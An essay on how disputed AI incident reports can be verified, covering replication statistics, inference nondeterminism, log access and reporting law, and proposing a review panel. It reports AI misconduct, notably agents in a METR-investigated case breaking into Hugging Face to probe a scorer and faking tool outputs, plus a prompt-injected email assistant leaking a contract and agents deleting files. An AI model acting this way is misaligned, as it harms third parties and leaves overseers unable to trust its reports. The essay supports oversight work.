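How much a replication should change a panel's mind depends on how often false reports replicate. Suppose 60% of true disputed reports reproduce, and 40% of invented ones do because their inventors chose a familiar kind of failure. A successful replication then multiplies the odds that a report is true by 1.5, and a failed one multiplies them by two thirds. A panel that began at 50% would move to 60% or 40%. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones. Wang and colleagues could do so by mixing made-up reports with genuine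 ones.

Replication is more useful when both sides accept the event but dispute its cause, as with Amazon's outage and its coding tool Kiro. A matched control could test whether broad permissions lead an agent to delete an environment. But in a replication of the Kiro incident, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 33 sessions, and no model did so in a version with cloud-management tools. The public reports describe the deletion but omit most of the details of the earlier session that would settle the dispute, so the replication's builders had to guess what led the tool to delete the environment.

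A replication could refute a report more firmly by showing that even a reckless script couldn't cause the harm with the permissions the report describes. The report must then be wrong about the permissions, the harm or the agent's part in it.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

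| True failure rate | Chance of appearing in 15 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 2,995 |

Fifteen clean runs are therefore evidence against a common failure but hardly any evidence against a rare one. Wang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the failure rate using the 95% Wilson bound, a standard formula for uncertain proportions. With no failures in *n* runs, the bound is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). That gives about 20% for 15 runs, 11% for 30, and 5.5% for GPT-5.6-luna's 66 clean runs of the Replit task. A limit of 5.5% is still consistent with one deletion in every 20 sessions.

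A failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would happen about 1,000 times a day in a product with a million daily sessions, yet most individual users would never see it. Someone who tries the same request 20 times without seeing the failure has learned very little.

At the prices Wang and colleagues paid, 3,000 sessions would cost a little over $1 with GPT-5.6-luna and about $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the figure of 3,000 assumes that the rebuilt situation fails as often as the original. If the builder has left out the detail that triggered the failure, 3,000 runs without a failure are no more informative than 15.

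### Why a real failure may not come back

Chance is the simplest reason a reported failure may not happen again. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token, repeated runs usually don't all give the same answer.

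Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer working at limited precision calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, so the order of additions changes the result. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which nobody can recreate from the user's side.

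Small differences grow when an agent acts on its own earlier output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

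Companies also change their models without telling users. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over four months they found 37 likely changes on 29 of the services. They can't tell a new model from a change of hardware or software, but either could stop a failure from recurring.

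A developer with full access may also struggle to reproduce a failure. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding product, Claude Code, had got worse. At first, neither staff use nor tests reproduced the problems, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company eventually traced them to three changes that affected different users at different times. One change introduced a bug that made the product discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the engineers, who took over a week to find the cause.

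The users were right, but a panel that tested only fresh, short sessions would have missed the forgetfulness. To make a report of that bug useful, users needed to mention that the session had sat idle, which few would think to do.

External systems change as well. The web page that misled an agent may have a new owner, and a company that has fixed a security hole won't reopen it for a test.

### Replaying the same session exactly

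Engineers can remove the variation between identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them.

Later systems have reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of about 34%. SGLang also lets users set a seed, the number that fixes the random choices, for each request, which makes an answer repeatable even above temperature zero. But one user's request for a repeatable answer can slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which one such request among 11 cut a server's output by 56%, and proposes checking and redoing only the requests that need repeatability.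 *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to standard shapes, because repeatability doesn't require full independence from the batch.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem". That seems right for a company repeating its own recent session. A panel would need the same weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), software, hardware type, random seed and complete input, including instructions the user never saw. With these, exact repetition would show what the model produces from that input, which is much stronger evidence than the output from a rebuilt situation. If the panel guessed the input wrongly, each exact repetition would reproduce that error.

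### Checking whether a model wrote a text

A panel may not need to make the failure happen again if it can check the original output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, offer a method that tolerates rounding differences. The software adds a random number *g*, which the seed determines, to the model's score *s* for each possible token, and picks the token with the highest total:

total = *s* + *Tg*, where *T* is the temperature

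A checker with the same weights, input and seed recalculates these totals and subtracts each submitted token's total from the highest total. If the submitted token matches the checker's top token, the gap is zero. In tests with honest providers, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could also detect, within 300 tokens, when a provider had secretly used a cheaper, less precise version of the model.

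A forged chatbot reply should produce many large gaps. A genuine reply should too if the user has removed an instruction to play a villain from the transcript, because the checker would be working from the wrong input. Karvonen and colleagues tested faulty providers, not forged transcripts, so someone would have to confirm this before a panel relied on it.

Replication is difficult in practice because only the developer has the weights of most commercial models, and the developer may also be the party under suspicion. The random seed is normally lost unless the developer stored it. Without the seed, a checker can still measure how likely the model is to produce the reported text, but many different texts would pass this test.

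Companies could instead store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each reply. This needs no seed, but the fingerprint proves only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. That is a serious weakness in a dispute, because somebody could write any text, run it through the model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

Outsiders without access to the weights can still learn a little about which model they are testing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from the pattern of its one-word answers to trivial questions. This works only on the model a company is serving now, so it can't show which one produced last month's transcript. A panel could monitor popular services continuously to know whether a model had changed between the incident and the test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect such changes from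 ordinary replies at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods.

### Keeping retired models

All of these checks become impossible if the developer deletes the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

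In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi thought the commitment went beyond anything other AI companies had done, but noted that people still needed some form of access to old models. The commitment doesn't give an outside panel any right to run them. It also lasts only as long as the company, and a bankrupt developer's old failures may be the ones that most need investigating.

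Weights are also only part of a product. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 was in the software around the model, so someone who loaded the same model's preserved weights in a clean test environment ten years later would not reproduce the failure.

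## Investigations with access to logs and systems

Investigators who can examine the system that failed have less need to rebuild it. A car's recorded data or an AI company's stored transcripts come from the event itself, and they can show that an honest witness drew the wrong conclusion, as happened after a 2021 car crash in Texas.

### The empty driver's seat in Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential street in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both people in it. Local police soon said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. Reuters reporters Shepardson and Jin write that this raised questions about Tesla's driver-assistance systems and led to widespread news coverage.

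The police had good reason for their belief, because the driver's seat was empty when people found the car. A panel that had only their statement and photographs of the wreck might well have accepted that the car was driving itself.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, can legally demand evidence. It first tested a similar Tesla at the crash site, checking the cruise control and automatic steering, which must both be on for Tesla's Autopilot to work (NTSB preliminary report, 2021). According to Fortune (2023), Autopilot could not have been in use because the street had no lane lines.

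Investigators also examined the steering wheel and read the car's event data recorder. In October the NTSB (2021) announced that people were in both front seats when the car crashed, and that an impact had damaged the wheel. According to the final report, published in February 2023, the driver had hit the front airbag, bending the wheel, and had then apparently moved to the back, leaving the driver's seat empty.

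NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The data showed no use of Autopilot during that period of ownership.

The police had described the seat correctly, but nobody had seen who was in it at the moment of impact. The test with the second car was especially valuable because it didn't depend on the crashed car's data. It also showed that the system blamed for the crash could not have been steering on that street, which is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt to reproduce an error.

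The full investigation took almost 22 months. The OECD's monitor, by comparison, adds articles to an event for four days.

Data can also show what a person did while an automated system was on. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy after its driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that data from the car indicated the driver manually overrode the system before the crash. This finding is preliminary, but a bystander could not have provided it.

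### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what the outsiders found.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and the influence of the test itself. OpenAI set the period they investigated, 26 June to 13 July.

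The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought (the working text a model produces before it acts). They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had shared, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask the company for data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated.

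Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used AI agents to search for particular kinds of behaviour and then read selected passages themselves. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The investigators also tested whether the records were complete by trying to trace messages on the board to the agents that had written them. On the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, they traced three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the coverage at roughly 30%, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts for the third visit, some of which the investigators already had. In the final set of transcripts, the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages,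 93 of them to the exact action.

A panel should copy this test. An outsider can compare two records of the same events that ought to match, and so detect missing material without relying on the company's word. But OpenAI supplied both records, and an agent that never wrote on the board would not appear in the sample.

### What the agents did, and why

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs could not be exploited in the specified way.

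Agents on the board had found another way to get the flags, but their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for breaking the rules. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

Part of the evidence for this is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% and in solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate.

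The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts in this way, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag. A panel with only Hugging Face's records would have seen agents searching private data and might reasonably have concluded that they wanted the answers. It could hardly have guessed that they were acting on a mistaken belief about the scoring.

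Early public accounts were wrong on a more basic point. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that they described a single system straying from its task, an account that the later investigations replaced.

The transcripts also show that agents often recognised the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

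### What METR left uncertain

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked, so they misrepresented what had happened. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators learned of the successful fakes only on their third visit, and OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. Having more transcripts helped, but the investigators may also have missed fakes in the first 285. If fakes were as common there as in the full set, about 20 of those transcripts contained one.

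The investigators' use of AI agents to search is another source of doubt. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents tended to write summaries from the viewpoint of the agent they were examining, and one summary did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to a private code repository was malicious. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed. A panel could reduce this risk by repeating some of the searches with another developer's model.

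METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It thought agents were unlikely to have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but couldn't rule it out. The conclusions about motive also depend on what the models wrote, and a model's written reasoning may omit something that affected its choice.

The agreed scope excluded other questions, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that independent investigators should also examine root causes, and acknowledged that doing so could take weeks or months.

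OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they mark it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. METR needs an invitation for its next investigation, unlike the NTSB, which can investigate Tesla crashes without the company's goodwill.

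### When a search of the logs finds nothing

Companies often respond to an allegation by saying they checked their logs and found nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the relevant logs they checked and how well they searched.

Suppose a review covers a share *c* of the sessions in which an event could have happened, and would recognise the event with probability *s* if it came across it. If the event is equally likely to be in any session, finding nothing multiplies the odds that it happened by:

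1 − *cs*

With *s* at 0.9, finding nothing in a review of 30% of the sessions lowers the odds by only about a quarter, while finding nothing in a review of 95% lowers them by about 85%. The same reasoning applies to the failed search for the Snowy Owl at Oakland airport.

In July 2026, after a review of 141,006 test sessions, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real outside systems during three security tests. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, which the review had missed because it omitted some sessions. Raftari (2026) concludes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage".

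### The records a later judgement needs

One input and one reply may be enough to judge a complaint about a simple chatbot, but an agent may take hundreds of steps and may delete something because of a file it read an hour earlier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain, including the message history, the agent's permissions, its tools and their versions, and what it read from and wrote to memory.

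Each kind of record would help with a different dispute:

| Record | A dispute it could help settle |
|---|---|
| Prompts and full context | Did the user tell the chatbot to play a villain? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did an agent or a person delete the television season? |
| Exact model version and settings | Would a test today use the same system? |
| Permissions | Could the agent have deleted the files at all? |
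| Timestamps | Did the agent act before or after the order to stop? |

Records also have to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, those whose uses the law treats as especially sensitive, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify fields for tool calls or memory. They also warn that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. California's bird committee could accept a warbler reported decades after the sighting because the observer's description still existed. A panel reviewing an old AI incident would have no comparable record if the company had deleted its logs after six months.

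### What a tamper-evident log proves

A company that holds the only copy of a log could edit it before handing it over. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable by using a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code.

The company calculates a hash for each entry and lodges it with an outside service that records the date. To protect the order of entries as well, it can include the previous hash in each calculation:

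*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

An investigator later recalculates the hashes from the company's log. If they match the lodged hashes, nobody has altered those entries since the recorded date. If somebody has changed, say, the fifth entry, its hash and every later one won't match.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes such a system, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Brömme acknowledges that matching hashes prove that an entry existed in its present form by a certain date, but not that the entry is true or that the log is complete. If the logging software never recorded an action, there is no hash to check. If someone replaced an entry before the software hashed it, the replacement will pass every later test. A transcript with "SPOOFTEST" in it would also pass, since the false output was there from the start.

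California's bird committee has a similar guarantee because its secretary keeps original descriptions separate from later additions. But even if a description is unaltered, the observer may have misidentified the bird.

To find omissions in a system's log, a panel needs a second record that the system doesn't control. If an agent deleted files on a customer's server, the server's own log should record the deletion. If the two logs don't match, the panel knows where to look, even if it can't yet tell which log is wrong.

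### Who must report, and who may check

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market under their own name, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. A company must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days for a death, and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

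Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the logging requirements. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade body Leaseurope. A company could therefore have to report an incident before it has to keep the logs needed to explain it. Article 73 may achieve little before December 2027, though, because it covers only high-risk systems.

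California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has adopted California's definition. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives a 72-hour deadline for New York and a start date of 1 January 2027.

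| Law | Who reports | Normal deadline | Who checks the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | The provider investigates, and authorities may inspect |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | No clear duty to verify |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No clear duty to verify |

Under Article 73 the provider must investigate its own incident and cooperate with the authorities. It must tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authorities must take "appropriate measures" within seven days, but the article doesn't oblige them to check the provider's explanation. They can check it, because the EU's general rules on product safety let them demand documents and inspect premises.

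A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments to the Act expand the Office's supervisory and enforcement powers.

Investigators have weaker rights of access in the two American states. Perez describes state AI laws as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose. A duty to report doesn't by itself let an official inspect the underlying logs, and Perez argues for new rules that would give authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to evidence.

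All three laws also let the company decide first whether an incident must be reported. A provider that believes its system wasn't involved will conclude that it has nothing to report, even if the injured person alleges that it was. Much can depend on that decision. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, injured nobody, so it would probably count under California's definition only if the models had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. METR needed the transcripts to determine whether agents were deceiving their developer or trying to fool a scorer.

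Most of the disputed reports described earlier would probably fall outside these laws, because nobody died and an ordinary coding or editing agent is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Even so, a deleted syllabus or a lost television season matters a great deal to the people affected.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons not to hand over everything. Logs may contain users' medical questions, passwords or business plans, and the EU's data-protection law limits what a company may share. Even with names removed, people can sometimes work out whose data it is. Pustozerova and colleagues add that attackers might target the reporting system itself, since its incident files would contain details of many weaknesses.

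The privacy objection is often weaker than it sounds for an individual complaint. The person complaining is usually the user whose session is in dispute, and can consent to its release. An investigator checking whether an agent issued a deletion command doesn't need to read anyone else's conversations. The session may still contain other people's data, such as records from a customer database, but the company could mask it before release.

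Investigators can also read sensitive material without taking it away. OpenAI let the METR team examine unredacted transcripts on its premises but limited what they could publish. The team's private report contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Storing hashes of the logs outside the company also protects secrets, because the logs themselves don't leave.

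Trade secrets are harder to handle because readers may need the withheld detail to check the work. For example, OpenAI removed the method METR used to count certain system resets, so outsiders can't repeat that calculation. The investigators judged that these details didn't matter to their conclusions, and readers have to trust that judgment. This is still much better than trusting the company alone, if the investigators saw the originals and can publicly object when a redaction hides something important.

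Compulsory access could also lead companies to keep fewer logs, since an investigator can't demand a record that doesn't exist. A rule setting a minimum retention period would limit this only if it also specified which records to keep. Otherwise a company could store six months of login times, delete the tool calls and still comply.

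## Applying the committee procedure to AI incident reports: a worked design

A panel on AI incidents without legal powers could judge only the evidence that users and companies chose to send it. California's bird committee works under the same limit, so its bylaws are a good place to start. This section proposes a design based on them and tests it on three fictitious reports.

The panel has nine voting members and a secretary who handles the files. It reviews only disputed reports and follows the California committee's voting procedure. Members vote independently in the first round, and two "not accept" votes can defeat a report on the main question. If a report remains undecided, its file goes back to the members with everyone's comments for another vote.

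### The file and the grounds for turning it down

The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues would make a good form. Reporters are instructed to describe what the system observably did and avoid causal explanations, much as bird committees want a description of the bird itself rather than the picture in a field guide. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The template also requires a model version, which many users cannot find out, so the panel should accept "unknown" there too.

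California's committee circulates observers' names with the file, but this panel's secretary would remove them so that members don't trust a well-known engineer more than an unknown customer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats reporters' anonymity as one of seven basic design choices.

Three of California's four grounds for non-acceptance translate fairly well:

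| California's ground | The panel's ground | What members ask |
|---|---|---|
| Identification not established | AI involvement not established | Did the event happen, and did an AI system help to cause it? |
| Natural occurrence questionable | Staged, tested or human-directed | Did someone set up the failure in order to see it or show it? |
| Date or location uncertain | Model version or time uncertain | Which system was it, and when? |

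The fourth ground, about whether an introduced bird population has established itself, has no use here.

"AI involvement not established" covers more than its bird equivalent. Members would use it to reject both a forged screenshot and a report of a deletion that a human employee made. They would apply the AI Incident Database's but-for test, so they wouldn't have to divide the blame between a tool and the person using it.

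The second ground should apply only when someone arranged the failure as a test or demonstration and the harm did not spread beyond it. A broader reading would also cover every deepfake fraud, since somebody directs the AI in each one, but Atherton and McGregor rightly count intentional misuse as an incident. The ground would not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test but damaged another company.

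In California, members can reject a record on natural occurrence or date only if they have accepted the identification, and a published rejection on natural occurrence says that they accepted it. The panel should do the same on both of its other grounds. If its only doubt about a report is the version number, it should tell the person who lost files to an AI agent that, rather than just "not accepted".

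### A separate mark for reruns

Each decision also carries one of three marks: "recurred", "did not recur" or "could not be rerun". The first two include the number of runs. A member may not vote against a report merely because the failure did not recur, since even dozens of clean runs can't rule out a rare failure.

A rerun should affect the vote in two situations. The first is when a report claims the failure happens every time, but a few reruns under the same conditions don't produce it. The second is when a rerun shows that the harm was impossible with the permissions the report describes. Reproducing the failure isn't enough by itself for the committee to accept a report.

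### Three invented reports

In report 2026-014, an accountant asked an AI agent to remove duplicate invoices, and it deleted a shared folder of 4,200 originals. The vendor confirms from its logs that the agent issued the command, and the customer's server log matches. The vendor disputes only the cause, saying the accountant gave the agent too much access. Eight members accept the report. The ninth votes "human-directed", because the accountant did ask the agent to delete something, but one such vote can't block acceptance.

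> The panel accepted the report that an AI agent deleted the files during ordinary use. It did not decide who was to blame. The deletion recurred in 7 of 40 reruns.

In report 2026-015, a patient says that a chatbot advised doubling the dose of a heart medicine. A hospital letter confirms an overdose but does not give its cause. The only evidence of the advice is a screenshot from March. The vendor withdrew the model in June, no longer has the March logs, and says that its filters would have blocked such a reply.

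Five members accept the report in the first round, three find AI involvement not established, and one finds the version uncertain. With four votes against it, the report goes to a second round. Members comment that anyone can edit a web page before capturing it and that the vendor has sent no evidence about its filters. In the second vote, three members accept the report and six vote against it, five of whom doubt AI involvement.

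> The panel classed this report as "Not accepted: AI involvement not established." The evidence did not show that the chatbot wrote this reply. The panel did not find that the reporter was mistaken or dishonest, or that the chatbot worked correctly. No rerun was possible because the vendor has withdrawn the model.

I would expect many real files to look like this one.

Either a copy of the conversation from the vendor's server or a link the patient sent to a friend at the time would justify reopening the case.

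In report 2026-016, a security researcher publishes a video of an email assistant forwarding a confidential contract to a stranger after reading an instruction hidden in a message. The vendor calls the video a fake. The researcher supplies the full session log and, when the secretary asks, admits to owning both mailboxes and writing the hidden instruction. All nine members agree that the assistant sent the contract, but seven vote "staged". The other two accept the report because a criminal could do the same thing.

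> Not accepted as an incident: staged, tested or human-directed (AI involvement accepted). Rerun: recurred in 18 of 20 runs.

The decision makes clear that the vendor was wrong about the fake. But anyone who counts only accepted reports will miss a fault that recurs nine times in ten. The California Bird Records Committee's Supplemental List offers a partial solution. It includes species whose only Californian records were rejected over doubts that the birds arrived naturally, if most members think the species could plausibly reach the state unaided. A similar list of demonstrated failures would show engineers what to fix without inflating the incident count.

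### Reviewers who work for the companies

Birdwatchers seldom have a financial stake in a vote, but many of the people best qualified to judge an AI failure work for a developer, own its shares or may want a job there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding all such experts could leave too few auditors. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs.

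Disclosure would not be enough under California's voting rule. If all nine members are impartial and each accepts a good file with probability 0.9, the file has a 0.77 chance of passing the first round. If one member always votes to protect an employer, the other eight must all accept, and the chance falls to 0.43. If two members do so, the file can never pass on AI involvement, so a threshold meant to keep doubtful birds off a list would let any two employees of a company veto reports about its products.

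Members with a financial tie to the company must therefore stand down from the case, and alternates should take their places, as in Minnesota. Employees of a rival company should stand down too, although their bias would matter less, because one guaranteed "accept" vote only slightly raises a file's chance of being accepted.

Independent first votes help a little, because a conflicted member can't lobby colleagues before they have made up their minds. Term limits do less than one might hope, because a member may still have the same employer when the term ends, and a member about to leave may be looking for a job at the company under review. Banning members from working for that company for a year or two afterwards would address the job-seeking problem more directly.

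The same problem affects organisations. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cautioned that the same organisation should not sell services to developers and later audit them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) finds that the bodies best placed to detect AI incidents rely on short-term grants and depend on the companies they monitor, and it recommends multi-year funding from outside the industry. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses a fund that would separate who pays from who evaluates.

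California's committee avoids the question by paying nobody. On an AI panel, that could favor people with a sympathetic employer in the industry, who may find it easiest to make time for unpaid work, in the evenings or during office hours. Paying members from an independent fund would widen the choice of members.

### Evidence that only the vendor holds

Having nine members vote independently doesn't protect the panel against a vendor that chooses which logs to send, because all nine read the same selection. The panel also can't count on seeing the vendor's own conclusions. The EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report the result.

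The panel can at least publish what it asked for and didn't get. How much a refusal should count against the vendor depends on why vendors refuse. Suppose they withhold 20% of logs that would clear them and 80% of logs that would confirm the report. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the report is true by four, so a 50% chance becomes 80%. But if privacy worries raise those rates to 80% and 95%, a 50% chance becomes only 54%. These figures are invented, and until someone measures the real ones, members should treat a refusal as weak evidence.

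The rule on reopening is more useful. A lawsuit may force a vendor to produce records years after the vote, and the panel could then reconsider the report. Later reports could also count as new evidence. Atherton and McGregor use the term "variant" for a separate incident with the same system and similar causes and harms. The patient's screenshot would be much more believable if people who had never heard of it reported five variants involving the same version of the chatbot.

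*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a different independent body that would also have little power. It would read companies' answers about who controls their AI systems and judge whether the answers are sound. It could show publicly that a company was going ahead without an answer, but it could not stop the company. The body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part within two years. An incident panel shouldn't copy that rule, because companies could then close the panel by refusing to take part.

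### Decisions that end up in court or in advertisements

A vendor could quote "not accepted" in a press release the same day. The sentence printed with each decision helps, but journalists may leave it out. A separate verdict of "contradicted", for reports that the evidence shows to be wrong, would probably work better. A vendor with real evidence against a report could seek that verdict, and readers would have reason to ask a vendor that advertised only "not accepted" why it hadn't obtained the stronger one. The Swedish television report might qualify if TV4 released its investigation, but the patient's screenshot would not.

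Acceptance has legal consequences too. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written account of a harm may be open to discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits were pending. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have a strong reason not to write them down, let alone send them to a panel that publishes its reasoning.

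Bird records committees have no rule for handling legal liability, because people don't sue over bird records. Aviation offers a better model. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that AI incident reporting should follow aviation in separating reports from liability. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, though lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports. Protecting the panel's opinions in a similar way would require legislation. If that protection didn't extend to the underlying logs, injured people would still have the evidence they need.

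The panel's members also need protection. Releasing named votes and comments, as California does, would expose them to pressure from companies with large legal departments, so releasing comments without names, as Virginia does, seems wiser. *Who Can Say No?* suggests registering its proposed body in a country that strongly protects published judgements, such as Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands.

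### More reports than volunteers

California's 50th annual report covers 208 records. At half an hour per record, one round of voting would take each member 104 hours. The OECD's monitor adds at least ten incidents and hazards a day, or about 3,650 a year. At the same rate, one round of voting on all of them would take each member 1,825 hours a year, which is a full-time job.

The panel would see only disputed reports, but AI files are longer than bird files. If it received 120 reports a year and each took three hours, a member would spend nine working weeks on a single round. The secretary could use AI tools to assemble and index the files. Atherton and McGregor warn that editors tend to trust generated summaries too readily, so members would still have to open the sources.

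Expedited review would help with familiar failures when the vendor confirms the event and a second log matches. Silence should not count as acceptance, although it does in California. Reports of events the vendor confirms would go through in two weeks, while those it denies would wait months for a vote, so a vendor could delay a decision by denying the event. The California committee doesn't publish pending records, but this panel should, along with the date it received each one and any evidence it is waiting for.

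Smaller groups could handle the less serious cases. If three members must all accept, a file that each accepts with probability 0.9 passes 73% of the time, close to the 77% for nine members, with a third of the work. But a weak file that only half of experts would accept would pass one time in eight with three members, compared with one time in 50 with nine. A single objection should therefore send the file to all nine.

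If there were still too many reports, the panel could review the most serious ones and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how often disputed reports hold up under examination.

### An investigation agency

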